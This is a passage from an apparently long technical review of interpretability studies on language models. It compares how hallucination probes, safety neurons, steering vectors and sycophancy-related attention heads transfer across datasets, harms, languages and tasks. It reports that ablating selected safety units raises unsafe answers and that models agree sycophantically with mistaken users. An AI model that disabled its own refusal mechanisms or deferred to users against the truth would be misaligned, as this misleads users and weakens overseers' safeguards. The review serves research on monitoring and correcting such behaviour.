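The two selections share four neurons, far more than chance would produce. Their Jaccard overlap is only 0.29, but resamples of TriviaQA itself overlapped by just 0.47 on average, so much of the difference between the two selections could come from the instability of the method. That instability is a weaker explanation for why the BioASQ and NQ-Open selections share no neurons. However, the NQ-Open selection contains only four neurons, so the comparison had little chance of finding a partial overlap.

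The number of shared neurons also doesn't predict how well a probe transfers. The NQ-Open probe reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, even though the two datasets shared no selected neurons. The weakest of the six transfers was from BioASQ to TriviaQA, the pair that shared the most. Cavus and colleagues' explanation for transfer without overlap is similar to the example of the ten neurons. They say the signal is distributed across many neurons, and each selection is a small sample of them.

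A few neurons appear in more than one selection. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was in the TriviaQA and BioASQ selections for Gemma 3 4B, and in the BioASQ selection for its medical version. A neuron in layer 26 recurred in a similar way. Cavus and colleagues propose both as targets for single-neuron ablation, but caution that each may only represent a larger group of correlated neurons.

A selection meant to find units that the model can do without can also remain useful even if it changes with the data. Eswar and colleagues ranked the rows of Llama-3.1-8B's weight matrices by their importance for predicting text, using Wikipedia articles and, separately, general web pages. With layer-wise relevance propagation, the least important 30 per cent of rows overlapped by 0.65 between the two sources, compared with about 0.18 by chance. Zeroing either set gave similar perplexities on Wikipedia text, 830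 for the Wikipedia selection and 732 for the web selection. Ranking by average activation was as stable across sources as it had been across samples, with an overlap of 0.94, but its choice of rows was just as poor as before.

### How different can the new data be?

Hallucination probes transfer better to new prompts than to new question sets. *HACK* (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA under one prompt setting and tested them under others, where they came within 5 per cent of probes trained on the new setting. In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026), probes trained on TriviaQA fell 5 to 16 percentage points short of probes trained on two other question sets, one based on dialogues and the other on specific people, places and things.

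Selections largely fail to transfer when the task changes as well as the dataset. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained sparse neuron probes for five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on six domains: general trivia, law, finance, school science, moral judgment and computer code. The probes' average AUROC was 0.783 when tested on their own domain and 0.563 when tested on another. The drop was similar in all five models.

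But the six datasets differ in task as well as subject. The finance questions ask the model to classify the sentiment of a sentence, and the code questions ask whether a piece of code contains a vulnerability. A wrong answer to either is a misclassification rather than an invented fact. The low average may therefore show that errors in classification and errors of factual recall produce different activations in a model, rather than that each field of knowledge has its own hallucination neurons. In the replication on Gemma 3 4B, all three datasets consisted of short factual questions, and transfer was much better.

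The code questions also lower the average. Probes trained on them reached only 0.585 on other code questions, so they had learned little that could transfer, and code is the source or the target in a third of the cross-domain tests. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains. The AUROC scores can't establish this, because a probe can fail even when the relevant neurons are the same, as in the example of neurons A and B. A cleaner test would keep the type of question fixed, vary only the subject, and compare both the probes and the selected neurons.

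A detector can score highly within one dataset by telling its tasks apart. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined RAGTruth, a dataset in which models answer questions, write summaries or turn structured data into text. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86 per cent of its data-to-text answers, 52 per cent of its answers to questions and 46 per cent of its summaries. A rule that flagged every data-to-text answer and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71, while the published detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.75.

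Activations make this shortcut easy to use. A linear probe on the last layer identified the data-to-text prompts perfectly, probably because their data has a distinctive format. A probe that Dubanowska and colleagues trained to detect hallucinations reached 0.80 on RAGTruth as a whole, but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task and 0.51 on SQuAD, a separate question-answering dataset. The probe read the whole residual stream, so a sparse selection that missed the right neurons can't explain its failure.

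Training a probe on more than one dataset doesn't necessarily make it work on a new one. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained hallucination detectors on two of three datasets and tested them on the third. Neither a plain linear probe nor a version with a learned addition to the prompt transferred reliably, probably because the datasets differed in both answer format and type of error. Anyone using a hallucination probe should therefore test it on the kind of task it will monitor, with right and wrong answers from that same task.

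### Refusal across kinds of harm

Chen and colleagues selected 20,000 safety neurons on one dataset of harmful requests and tested them on four others. They copied these neurons' activations from a safety-trained model into a version without safety training. In three models, this closed between 67 and 104 per cent of the gap in safety scores between the two. The copied activations came from running the safety-trained model on the new requests, so the experiment shows that the selection of neurons transfers, but not that a fixed change to their activations would also work.

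They also trained a classifier on 1,500 of these neurons to predict, before the model replied, whether the reply would be harmful. Trained on one dataset, it averaged 79.4 per cent accuracy on four others. This is promising, but the figure is hard to judge without knowing how common harmful replies were in each dataset.

Selections made separately for different kinds of harmful request overlap much less evenly. Eswar and colleagues selected the top 1 per cent of rows in Qwen3-8B for each of their five categories. The selections for hate and crime had a Jaccard overlap of 0.445, so each shared about 62 per cent of its rows with the other. The overlap between medical and legal requests was 0.287, or about 45 per cent of each selection. Hate and crime belonged to one group, and medical and legal requests to another. The overlap between a category in one group and a category in the other was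 at most 0.13, compared with about 0.005 by chance. The same two groups appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, but less distinctly.

Eswar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model organises refusal around types of harm, but it could also reflect the subject matter of the examples. Requests about hate and crime probably share more vocabulary with each other than with requests for medical or legal help, and every category's contrast includes such differences. Making two selections for the same category with different prompts and measuring their overlap would show how much of the separation is due to noise. A more direct test would be to select rows for one category and measure refusals in another. Eswar and colleagues suggest a related experiment for future work, in which a single selection is made from hate and crime examples together.

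They did test their selections on SorryBench, a separate benchmark with 450 harmful requests in 45 categories, and describe the result as strong transfer to unseen categories. But the figures for each selection seem to cover only the matching part of the benchmark. The unmodified Llama-3.2-1B refuses about 54 per cent of requests in the results for hate but 20 per cent in those for medicine, which would be impossible if both covered the same requests. The test therefore shows that the selections transfer to new requests of a similar kind, but not that they transfer to new kinds of harm.

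Even this transfer is less impressive when compared with the random control. The table gives the share of SorryBench requests that Llama-3.1-8B refused after the researchers zeroed either rows selected by layer-wise relevance propagation or rows chosen at random from the whole model.

| Category | Selected rows | Random rows |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 94% | 78% |
| Crime | 86% | 84% |
| Adult content | 70% | 60% |
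| Medical | 30% | 50% |
| Legal | 90% | 60% |

On the original test requests, the selected rows produced far more refusals of criminal requests than random rows. This advantage almost disappeared on SorryBench, and it reversed for medical requests. The medical and legal figures are especially uncertain because they appear to rest on about ten requests each. The high rates for random rows suggest that the model easily refuses many SorryBench requests, which leaves little room for a selection to show an advantage.

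### Safety neurons across languages

Translation changes the words of a request but keeps its subject. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used translated requests to look for safety neurons in English and in languages such as Chinese, Korean, Thai and Bengali. Their "neurons" are rows or columns of the weight matrices in the attention blocks, not MLP neurons. For each language, they selected neurons whose removal greatly changed the model's output on harmful requests but not on ordinary ones. They then kept the neurons that the language shared with English.

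Each language shared a somewhat different set of units with English, so no single list fit them all. The model tended to give fewer unsafe answers in languages that shared more units with English. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model reaches a common safety mechanism by different routes in different languages, because the languages differ in grammar and in how the model divides their words into tokens. The requests were translations of one another, so differences in topic can't explain the variation, but awkward translations or noise in the selection might.

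Silencing the shared units raised the rate of unsafe answers across the other languages on one benchmark, from 18 to 28 per cent in Qwen3-8B and from 34 to 41 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Silencing random units made almost no difference. Silencing each language's full set of safety units had a much larger effect, though Zhang and colleagues call the two comparable. It raised the average rate by 26 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 37 in Llama-3.1-8B, although these averages include English. Much of the safety units' effect in a given language therefore seems to depend on units that it doesn't share with English.

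In another experiment, the researchers trained only the English safety units of Llama-3.1-8B on safe responses in several languages, leaving out one language at a time. Unsafe answers became much rarer in the language left out. In Bengali, for example, they fell from 66–73 per cent to 13–15 per cent, depending on the benchmark. Safety training can therefore carry over to a new language, but the experiment had no control with random units, so it doesn't show how much the choice of units matters. When all the languages were included, training random units also reduced the average rate of unsafe answers, from 30 to 5 per cent on one benchmark, compared with 0.2 per cent for the selected units.

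### Steering when the prompt changes

For steering vectors, the classic test of transfer is Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built vectors from 40 multiple-choice datasets for Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-chat, then added each vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times its length. At each strength, they measured

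score of the answer that shows the behaviour − score of the other answer

and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line, which they call steerability, is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it does the opposite.

They changed the data by adding an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The instruction went either in the system prompt, which sets general rules for the model, or before the user's question. In two of the four tests, they built the vector without an instruction and applied it when the user had encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In the other two, they built it with an instruction in the system prompt and applied it when the user had asked for the opposite.

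Datasets that steered well under the original prompt usually steered well under the new one, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Rank correlation doesn't measure overall strength, however, and the vectors were weaker on average under the new prompt, especially in Qwen, and failed for several behaviours. Tan and colleagues found that vectors tended to transfer less well the more the new prompt changed the model's behaviour before any steering, but this explained little of the variation, with correlations of −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. Even a weak tendency is inconvenient, since people often use steering to produce behaviour that a model wouldn't normally show.

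The vector's effect also varied widely between questions in the same dataset, which the average doesn't show. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions, even when the prompt was unchanged. Part of the variation depended on whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels in the examples they used to build the vectors, so balancing wasn't enough to remove this dependence.

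Later work helps to predict some of these failures. Braun and colleagues linked closer agreement among the contrast pairs to better steering, and a researcher can check this agreement beforehand. However, the check doesn't show whether the vector will still work when the prompt changes. Braun's longer study found that writing the examples in a different format can also produce an almost unrelated vector.

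## Do different behaviours use the same activations?

If two behaviours use the same activations, it may be hard to change one without affecting the other. For example, silencing a few attention heads to make a model less sycophantic might also make it worse at spotting false statements. The strongest evidence of sharing comes from these two behaviours. Pandey ranked attention heads by how differently they respond to a user's right and wrong answers, and separately by how differently they respond to true and false statements. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, between 40 and 87 per cent of the top heads were the same in both rankings, with a median of 67 per cent.

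### Agreeing with a mistaken user and judging a statement

In the sycophancy task, a user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. In the other task, the model reads a similar claim, not attributed to a user, and says whether it is true or false. The two tasks use different trivia questions, so the overlap can't come from shared names or topics.

For each task, Pandey kept the top K of N heads, with K at about √N, so two random lists share about one head (K²/N). But the number of times by which an overlap exceeds chance depends on the size of the model. If two lists share a fraction f of their heads, the multiple is

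f × K ÷ (K²/N) = f × N/K ≈ f × √N

so the same fraction looks more impressive in a model with more heads.

| Model | Heads | Top heads per task | Shared | Fraction | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 | 87% | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 32 | 21 | 66% | 21 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 1,600 | 40 | 16 | 40% | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 | 79% | 56 |

Phi-4 has a higher multiple than Gemma-2-2B, even though the fraction its lists share is less than half as large. The shared fraction is therefore better for comparing models.

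Pandey varied the cutoff K from 5 to 50 in ten models, and the overlap was well above chance every time. It also exceeded chance in all eight models in which Pandey shuffled the heads only within their own layers. Even refusal and naming capital cities have layers in common, but this result means the two tasks must also share particular heads.

Almost any two tasks overlap somewhat. When Pandey compared sycophancy with unrelated tasks about sentiment and topic, the overlap was 4 to 7 times chance, compared with 12 to 25 times for tasks that involve correctness. These ranges may exaggerate the difference if they come from models of different sizes. A comparison within Gemma-2-2B avoids this problem. There, a different question-answering task that still required judging correctness shared 13 of 15 heads with sycophancy, and a version without that judgment shared five. Correctness therefore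 explains most of the overlap, but about a third of the heads are shared even without it.

The overlap also depends on the score used to rank the heads. In three models, Pandey ranked heads by patching them one at a time and measuring the effect on the answer. The top 15 heads for the two tasks had ten in common in Gemma-2-2B and eleven in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only three in Llama-3.1-8B. Three is still far more than expected by chance (about 0.2), but it is a much smaller fraction than the 66 per cent overlap under the original score in the same model.

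### Does the model notice the error?

Pandey calls the true-or-false task "factual lying", although the model does not lie in it. A separate test did instruct models to lie, and compared those prompts with ones that asked for honest answers. The heads it found overlapped with the sycophancy heads by 25 to 74 per cent in seven models. In Gemma-2-2B the overlap was six of 15 heads, 5.5 times what would be expected by chance, which is within the range for sentiment and topic. The evidence that sycophancy shares heads with deliberate lying is therefore weaker than the evidence that it shares them with judging whether statements are true.

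*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) objects that the shared heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion, because Pandey found them by comparing right opinions with wrong ones. The objection is a good one, since both of Pandey's main contrasts compare wrong claims with right ones rather than agreement with disagreement. A head that responds to any false claim would rank high on both lists even if it had no effect on whether the model agrees.

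This would still fit Pandey's main conclusion, that a sycophantic model detects the user's error and agrees anyway. But an average over all the wrong answers can't show this for models that usually correct the user. Gemma-2-2B agreed with only 28 per cent of the wrong answers, so the signal could come mostly from the other 72 per cent. Qwen3-8B is better evidence because it agreed with every wrong answer in the test. Its two lists still shared 25 of 34 heads, and a probe trained on its sycophancy prompts detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.85. Its own true-or-false answers were right only 50 per cent of the time, so its activations held information about correctness that its answers didn't reflect.

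### The same heads can carry different signals

Pandey contrasted agreement and disagreement with claims about matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Many of the same heads ranked highly again. All three lists shared 23 of 34 heads in Qwen3-8B, 24 of 72 in Llama-3.1-70B and 29 of 72 in Llama-3.3-70B, but only 4 of 15 in Gemma-2-2B.

However, the opinion direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction for factual correctness, with a cosine similarity between −0.14 and 0.14 in every model tested. By contrast, for sycophancy and false statements, the average cosine similarity between a head's outputs in the two tasks was 0.43 to 0.81, depending on the model.

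The same attention head can carry separate signals for two behaviours. Suppose a head adds a vector of length 3 to the residual stream when a claim is false, and a perpendicular vector of length 3 when the model agrees with an opinion. Pandey's score measures only length, so the head scores 3 on both tasks and appears on both lists. A detector that reads the first direction can't pick up the opinion signal. Removing that direction leaves the opinion signal intact, but silencing the head removes both. So whether two behaviours can be changed separately depends on the intervention as well as the location.

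Even the shared heads may matter little for opinions. When Pandey silenced the heads on all three lists, agreement with opinions changed by −2 points in Gemma-2-2B, 0 in Qwen3-8B, +3.5 in Llama-3.1-70B and −6.5 in Llama-3.3-70B. Only the last change was clearly different from zero. The Qwen3-8B result is weak evidence because the model agreed with every opinion before and after.

The distinction between heads and directions also helps reconcile Pandey's results with earlier work. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some directions detect falsehood across many domains while others work in only one, and that the latter are better for steering. Pandey reports that the truth probes in that paper reached an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.62 on sycophancy in chat models, and argues that probes on the whole stream pick up details specific to one task. Pandey's own probes, which were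 trained on sycophancy and tested on true and false statements, reached 0.83 to 0.85 in three models but 0.61 in the smallest. The earlier probes were tested the other way round, and transfer one way doesn't guarantee transfer the other way.

### What happens when the shared heads are silenced

Silencing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy on true-or-false statements barely changed, from 69 to 70 per cent. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge. The heads rank near the top for judging statements, yet the model judges statements just as well without them. "Shared" therefore means only that the heads respond in both tasks, since they seem to be necessary for just one.

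On the same accuracy test, Qwen2.5-32B scored 68.5 per cent before and 67.5 per cent after, which supports this reading. Qwen3-8B scored 50 per cent both times, which is what guessing would give, so it had no above-chance accuracy to lose.

As a control, Pandey silenced randomly chosen heads whose output matrices were the same size as those of the shared heads. The table shows how much each intervention raised the score for agreeing with the user relative to the score for disagreeing.

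| Model | Shared heads silenced | Matched random heads silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | **−1.64** | −0.01 |

The shared heads had a larger effect than the matched ones in all six models, though only slightly in Mistral-7B. In Qwen3-8B, however, silencing the shared heads reduced sycophancy by 61 percentage points. If these heads only signalled errors, silencing them should have increased sycophancy or left it at 100 per cent. Pandey attributes the difference in sign to each model's starting balance between agreeing and disagreeing. That is possible, but it would mean that the heads' location alone is not enough to predict whether silencing them will reduce sycophancy.

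In a further test, Pandey silenced all the attention heads and then restored the top shared ones. With only two heads restored, Gemma-2-2B agreed with wrong answers 58 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the intact model on the same prompts. Removing these heads from an intact model and restoring some of them to a disabled one therefore both raised agreement above the normal rate. The agreement rate alone can't show that the heads do the same job in both conditions, because a badly damaged model may agree for other reasons.

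In the 70-billion-parameter models, the shared heads no longer appear necessary. Replacing their outputs with averages raised sycophancy by 3.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17, and by 3 points in Llama-3.3-70B. Copying the heads' outputs from prompts with right answers into prompts with wrong ones still recovered about 13 per cent of the difference between the two, while copying those of random heads recovered almost none. Pandey attributes this to large models having spare routes for the same information. This fits the self-repair that other researchers have found, but Pandey didn't identify or disable these routes.

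The method of ablation may matter too. In Llama-3.3-70B, setting the shared heads' outputs to zero greatly changed the answer scores, whereas replacing the outputs with their averages hardly changed the agreement rate. Zeroing also removes the constant part of the outputs, which may be unrelated to correctness.

### What later training changed

Meta made Llama-3.3-70B by giving the base model behind Llama-3.1-70B a new round of assistant training. Sycophancy fell from 39 to 3.5 per cent, but the top 72 heads for each of the two tasks still had 51 in common, compared with 57 in the older model. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised sycophancy by 27 percentage points in the newer model and 10.5 in the older one. Pandey concludes that training masks the mechanism without removing it.

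The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Each version shares many heads between the two tasks, but we can't tell from the numbers how many of the 51 heads are among the earlier 57. With the direction removed, the new model's sycophancy would be about 30 per cent, still lower than the old model's with nothing removed, so the new training must have changed something that this intervention doesn't undo.

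Pandey also trained two small models against sycophancy, using 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The preferred reply corrected users who were wrong and agreed with users who were right. Sycophancy fell from 28 to 2 per cent in Mistral-7B and from 52 to 28 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained on sycophancy prompts detected false statements almost as well as before the training. Its AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. Training on randomly shuffled preferences changed the AUROC by at most 0.002.

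Unsurprisingly, the signal remains after this training, because a model must distinguish right answers from wrong ones to correct mistaken users and agree with the others. The signal is useful for monitoring errors, but its persistence isn't evidence that the model is still secretly sycophantic.

### One set of neurons and four kinds of compliance

Gao and colleagues make a broader claim about H-Neurons, MLP neurons they selected by comparing right and wrong answers to trivia questions. They multiplied these neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 in six models and measured four behaviours they had not used to select the neurons.

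| Behaviour | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|
| Accepting a false premise | The model answers the question without correcting the premise |
| Trusting a misleading context | The model adopts false information from the prompt |
| Yielding to doubt | The model replaces a right answer with a wrong one after the user questions it |
| Following harmful instructions | The model gives a harmful answer |

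All four generally became more common as the factor rose, with an average slope of about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of the factor, as the plots suggest, increasing the factor from 0 to 3 raised compliance by about nine points in the smaller models and seven in the larger ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that the neurons encode a general tendency to over-comply, meaning to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model invents an answer because the user expects one.

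A general disturbance to the model could explain part of the pattern. Correcting a premise and refusing a harmful request both require the model to do something other than answer the question or comply, and a disturbed model might stop doing this while still writing fluently. It might also replace right answers with wrong ones because it had become less accurate, regardless of what the user said.

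The results with misleading contexts are harder to explain as general damage. These prompts ask for an answer based on the false information, so a model that complies is following its instructions. Damage should make compliance less common, but amplifying the neurons (a factor above 1) made it more common. Suppressing them (a factor below 1) made it less common, which also favours Gao and colleagues' reading over general damage.

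However, compliance with false premises and harmful instructions dipped at intermediate factors in some models, and yielding to doubt in Gemma-3-4B rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification may push the model into states outside its normal range. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which traces refusal and sycophancy, warns that the parts of a model that carry a steering intervention aren't necessarily the ones that normally produce the behaviour.

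Gao and colleagues describe no test in which they scaled random neurons. In the replication by Cavus and colleagues, silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered trivia accuracy less than silencing the selected ones, but still by more than half as much, so this control could matter. Cavus and colleagues also found much smaller effects than Gao and colleagues, though they measured accuracy rather than compliance. They suggest that their stricter labelling and small selections of seven to nine neurons may partly explain the difference.

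The way Gao and colleagues selected the neurons gives little direct support to the idea of over-compliance. The model answered every question in both sets of examples, so willingness to answer alone can't have separated the two sets. A tendency to answer without enough knowledge might have separated them, but so might a signal of uncertainty or a response to obscure names.

Scaling the neurons on prompts where compliance is appropriate, such as harmless instructions and questions with true premises, would help distinguish between the two explanations. If the model also followed harmless instructions more reliably, a general tendency to comply would become more likely. If it got worse at following them, disturbance would be the better explanation. The current evidence suggests that these neurons influence several behaviours, but doesn't show that a single tendency explains them all.

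### Is sycophancy one behaviour?

Gao and colleagues test sycophancy when a user expresses doubt without offering another answer, while Pandey tests it when the user proposes a specific one. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* notes that earlier work hadn't established whether models respond to these two kinds of pressure through the same mechanism. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found a clear sycophancy signal in only a small group of heads, mainly in the middle layers of a Gemma-3 model. Pandey reports that it also found limited overlap with truth directions, and attributes this to differences in prompt format.

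Researchers can also change a model's agreement and praise separately. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) built separate difference-in-means directions for agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with one who is right, and flattering the user. In three models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, adding one direction changed the corresponding behaviour with little effect on the other two. Changing the behaviours independently is stronger evidence of separate signals than finding a difference in activations alone.

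The geometry of the activations doesn't always explain such selectivity. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that activations during sycophantic agreement and factual agreement occupy different parts of the residual stream. The alignment between them was 0.153, compared with 0.317 for random divisions of the same examples. Steering sharply reduced sycophantic agreement while leaving agreement with correct statements of hard facts above 70 per cent. But the steering direction lay almost equally in both parts, so their separation can't explain the difference in effect.

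In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divide sycophancy by apparent motive: warmth, a wish for approval, and avoidance of conflict. They wrote 948 situations that involve social pressure and ran each one through Gemma-2-9B four times, once with a system prompt describing each motive and once with a prompt describing a neutral character. A linear probe identified the motive perfectly from layer 14 onwards. An AI judge that read only the replies chose correctly among five options 58 per cent of the time.

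The probe may have achieved a perfect score simply by detecting the system prompt's description of the motive. Jain and colleagues therefore also created situations that suggested a motive without a system prompt. A probe trained on these reached 97 per cent, though the situations differed in wording. Transfer between the two kinds of prompt, a more demanding test, was poor until the researchers subtracted a constant difference between them, and then reached 82 per cent at layer 22.

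The paper's detailed results show that warmth, approval and conflict avoidance mostly share attention heads, although its abstract describes their attention circuitry as distinct. Of the 96 heads in the six layers examined, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other two forms, and none mattered selectively for approval or conflict avoidance. Silencing all the leading warmth heads together accounted for less than 5 per cent of their layer's effect. The activations for the three forms also had a large common direction and differed mainly in smaller components.

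As Pandey also found for opinions, the same heads can take part in behaviours with different internal signals. The result also shows why a single sycophancy vector can work even if sycophancy is not a single behaviour, since the vector may capture only what the forms have in common. Jain and colleagues studied one model, and they caution that their names for the motives are convenient labels, not evidence that the model feels warmth or fear.

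### Refusal and sycophancy seem to peak in different layers

An exploratory comparison in Llama-3.1-8B found no sign that refusal and resistance to sycophancy share a mechanism, even though refusing a harmful request and correcting a mistaken user both fail to give the user what they want. The comparison used sparse autoencoders to look for features that influence each behaviour in layers 7 to 25. The strongest refusal feature was in layer 11 and the strongest sycophancy feature was in layer 18. The top five, ten and twenty features for the two behaviours did not overlap in any layer.

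The lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. Few features passed the threshold for influence, and in most of the listed layers at least one behaviour had none, so those layers could not show overlap. The search also considered only features close to each behaviour's own difference-in-means direction. If those directions differ, this filter alone will select different features. The sycophancy examples added the claim that three other AIs had agreed on a wrong answer, which is pressure from a group rather than from the user. The strongest sycophancy feature also responded to logical and mathematical notation in neutral prompts.

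*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) also found different patterns for the two behaviours, describing failures to refuse as a shift towards generating procedures and sycophancy as a broader weakening of independent evaluation. These descriptions depend on the method's labels for groups of activations, so they are more interpretive than a count of shared heads.

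These findings are consistent with the H-Neuron experiment, in which one small set of neurons affected both harmful compliance and yielding to doubt. A neuron can influence two behaviours without being among the most important for either, so behaviours with different top features are not necessarily independent.

### Using one task's selection for another

Researchers can test more directly whether two tasks share units by selecting units for one task and using them to change performance on the other. Yin, Ye and Durrett did this with attention heads in *LOFIT* (2024). They trained a scaling factor for every head, kept the 3 per cent of heads with the largest factors, and then trained a fixed vector to add to the output of each remaining head. To see whether the choice of heads mattered, they also trained the vectors for one task in heads chosen for another.

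The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The other heads were located using MQuAKE, which tests reasoning from invented facts, and CLUTRR, which tests reasoning about family relationships.

| Model | TruthfulQA heads | MQuAKE heads | CLUTRR heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | **60.5%** | 54.7% | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | **58.1%** | 45.8% | 47.1% | 46.6% |
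| Llama-2-13B | **56.7%** | 49.0% | 51.2% | 54.3% |

Heads chosen for another task did about as well as random ones, or worse. On CLUTRR, however, the choice of heads hardly mattered. In Llama-2-13B, CLUTRR's own heads gave 89.7 per cent, TruthfulQA's heads 90.4 and random heads 90.7. Some tasks therefore depend on particular heads more than others do. The experiment shows where training a small change works best, which may not be where the model normally performs the task. It still separated the tasks more clearly than the brain-imaging method did. With that method, disabling the arithmetic units impaired reasoning about beliefs more than disabling the belief units did.

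Transfer between two tasks can also depend on which one was used for training. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network to choose one sparse-autoencoder feature to amplify at each token that Gemma-2-2B generates. They rewarded it for correct answers on one task and then applied it to others. The network trained on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 10.3 percentage points. The network trained on GSM8K barely changed accuracy on MMLU, raising it by 0.2 points.

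Cho and colleagues take this asymmetry as a sign that the tasks share some internal processing, because they would expect similar damage in both directions if each network had learned shortcuts specific to its dataset. But the asymmetry could also arise without shared processing, because the tasks' answers differ in length. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so a poor choice of feature can do harm only once, whereas a mathematics solution runs to hundreds of tokens and the network intervenes at every one.

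The MMLU network had also learned mostly about format. Just restricting Gemma-2-2B to the four permitted letters raised its MMLU score from 51.5 to 55.2 per cent, close to the 55.6 per cent reached with the trained network. A network that mainly makes the model produce a valid letter could easily disrupt a worked solution in mathematics.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. A fall of 10.3 points to 31.0 per cent implies a starting score of about 41 per cent, but the unmodified model scores 54.6 per cent on GSM8K in the paper's main results. Cho and colleagues say they measured the baseline at the layer used for steering, but the choice of layer should make no difference when there is no steering. They also report that features trained on refusing harmful requests improved the score on a test of needless refusals by 1.3 points. This has the same problem, because the resulting score of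 86.35 per cent is exactly what the unmodified model scores in the main results.
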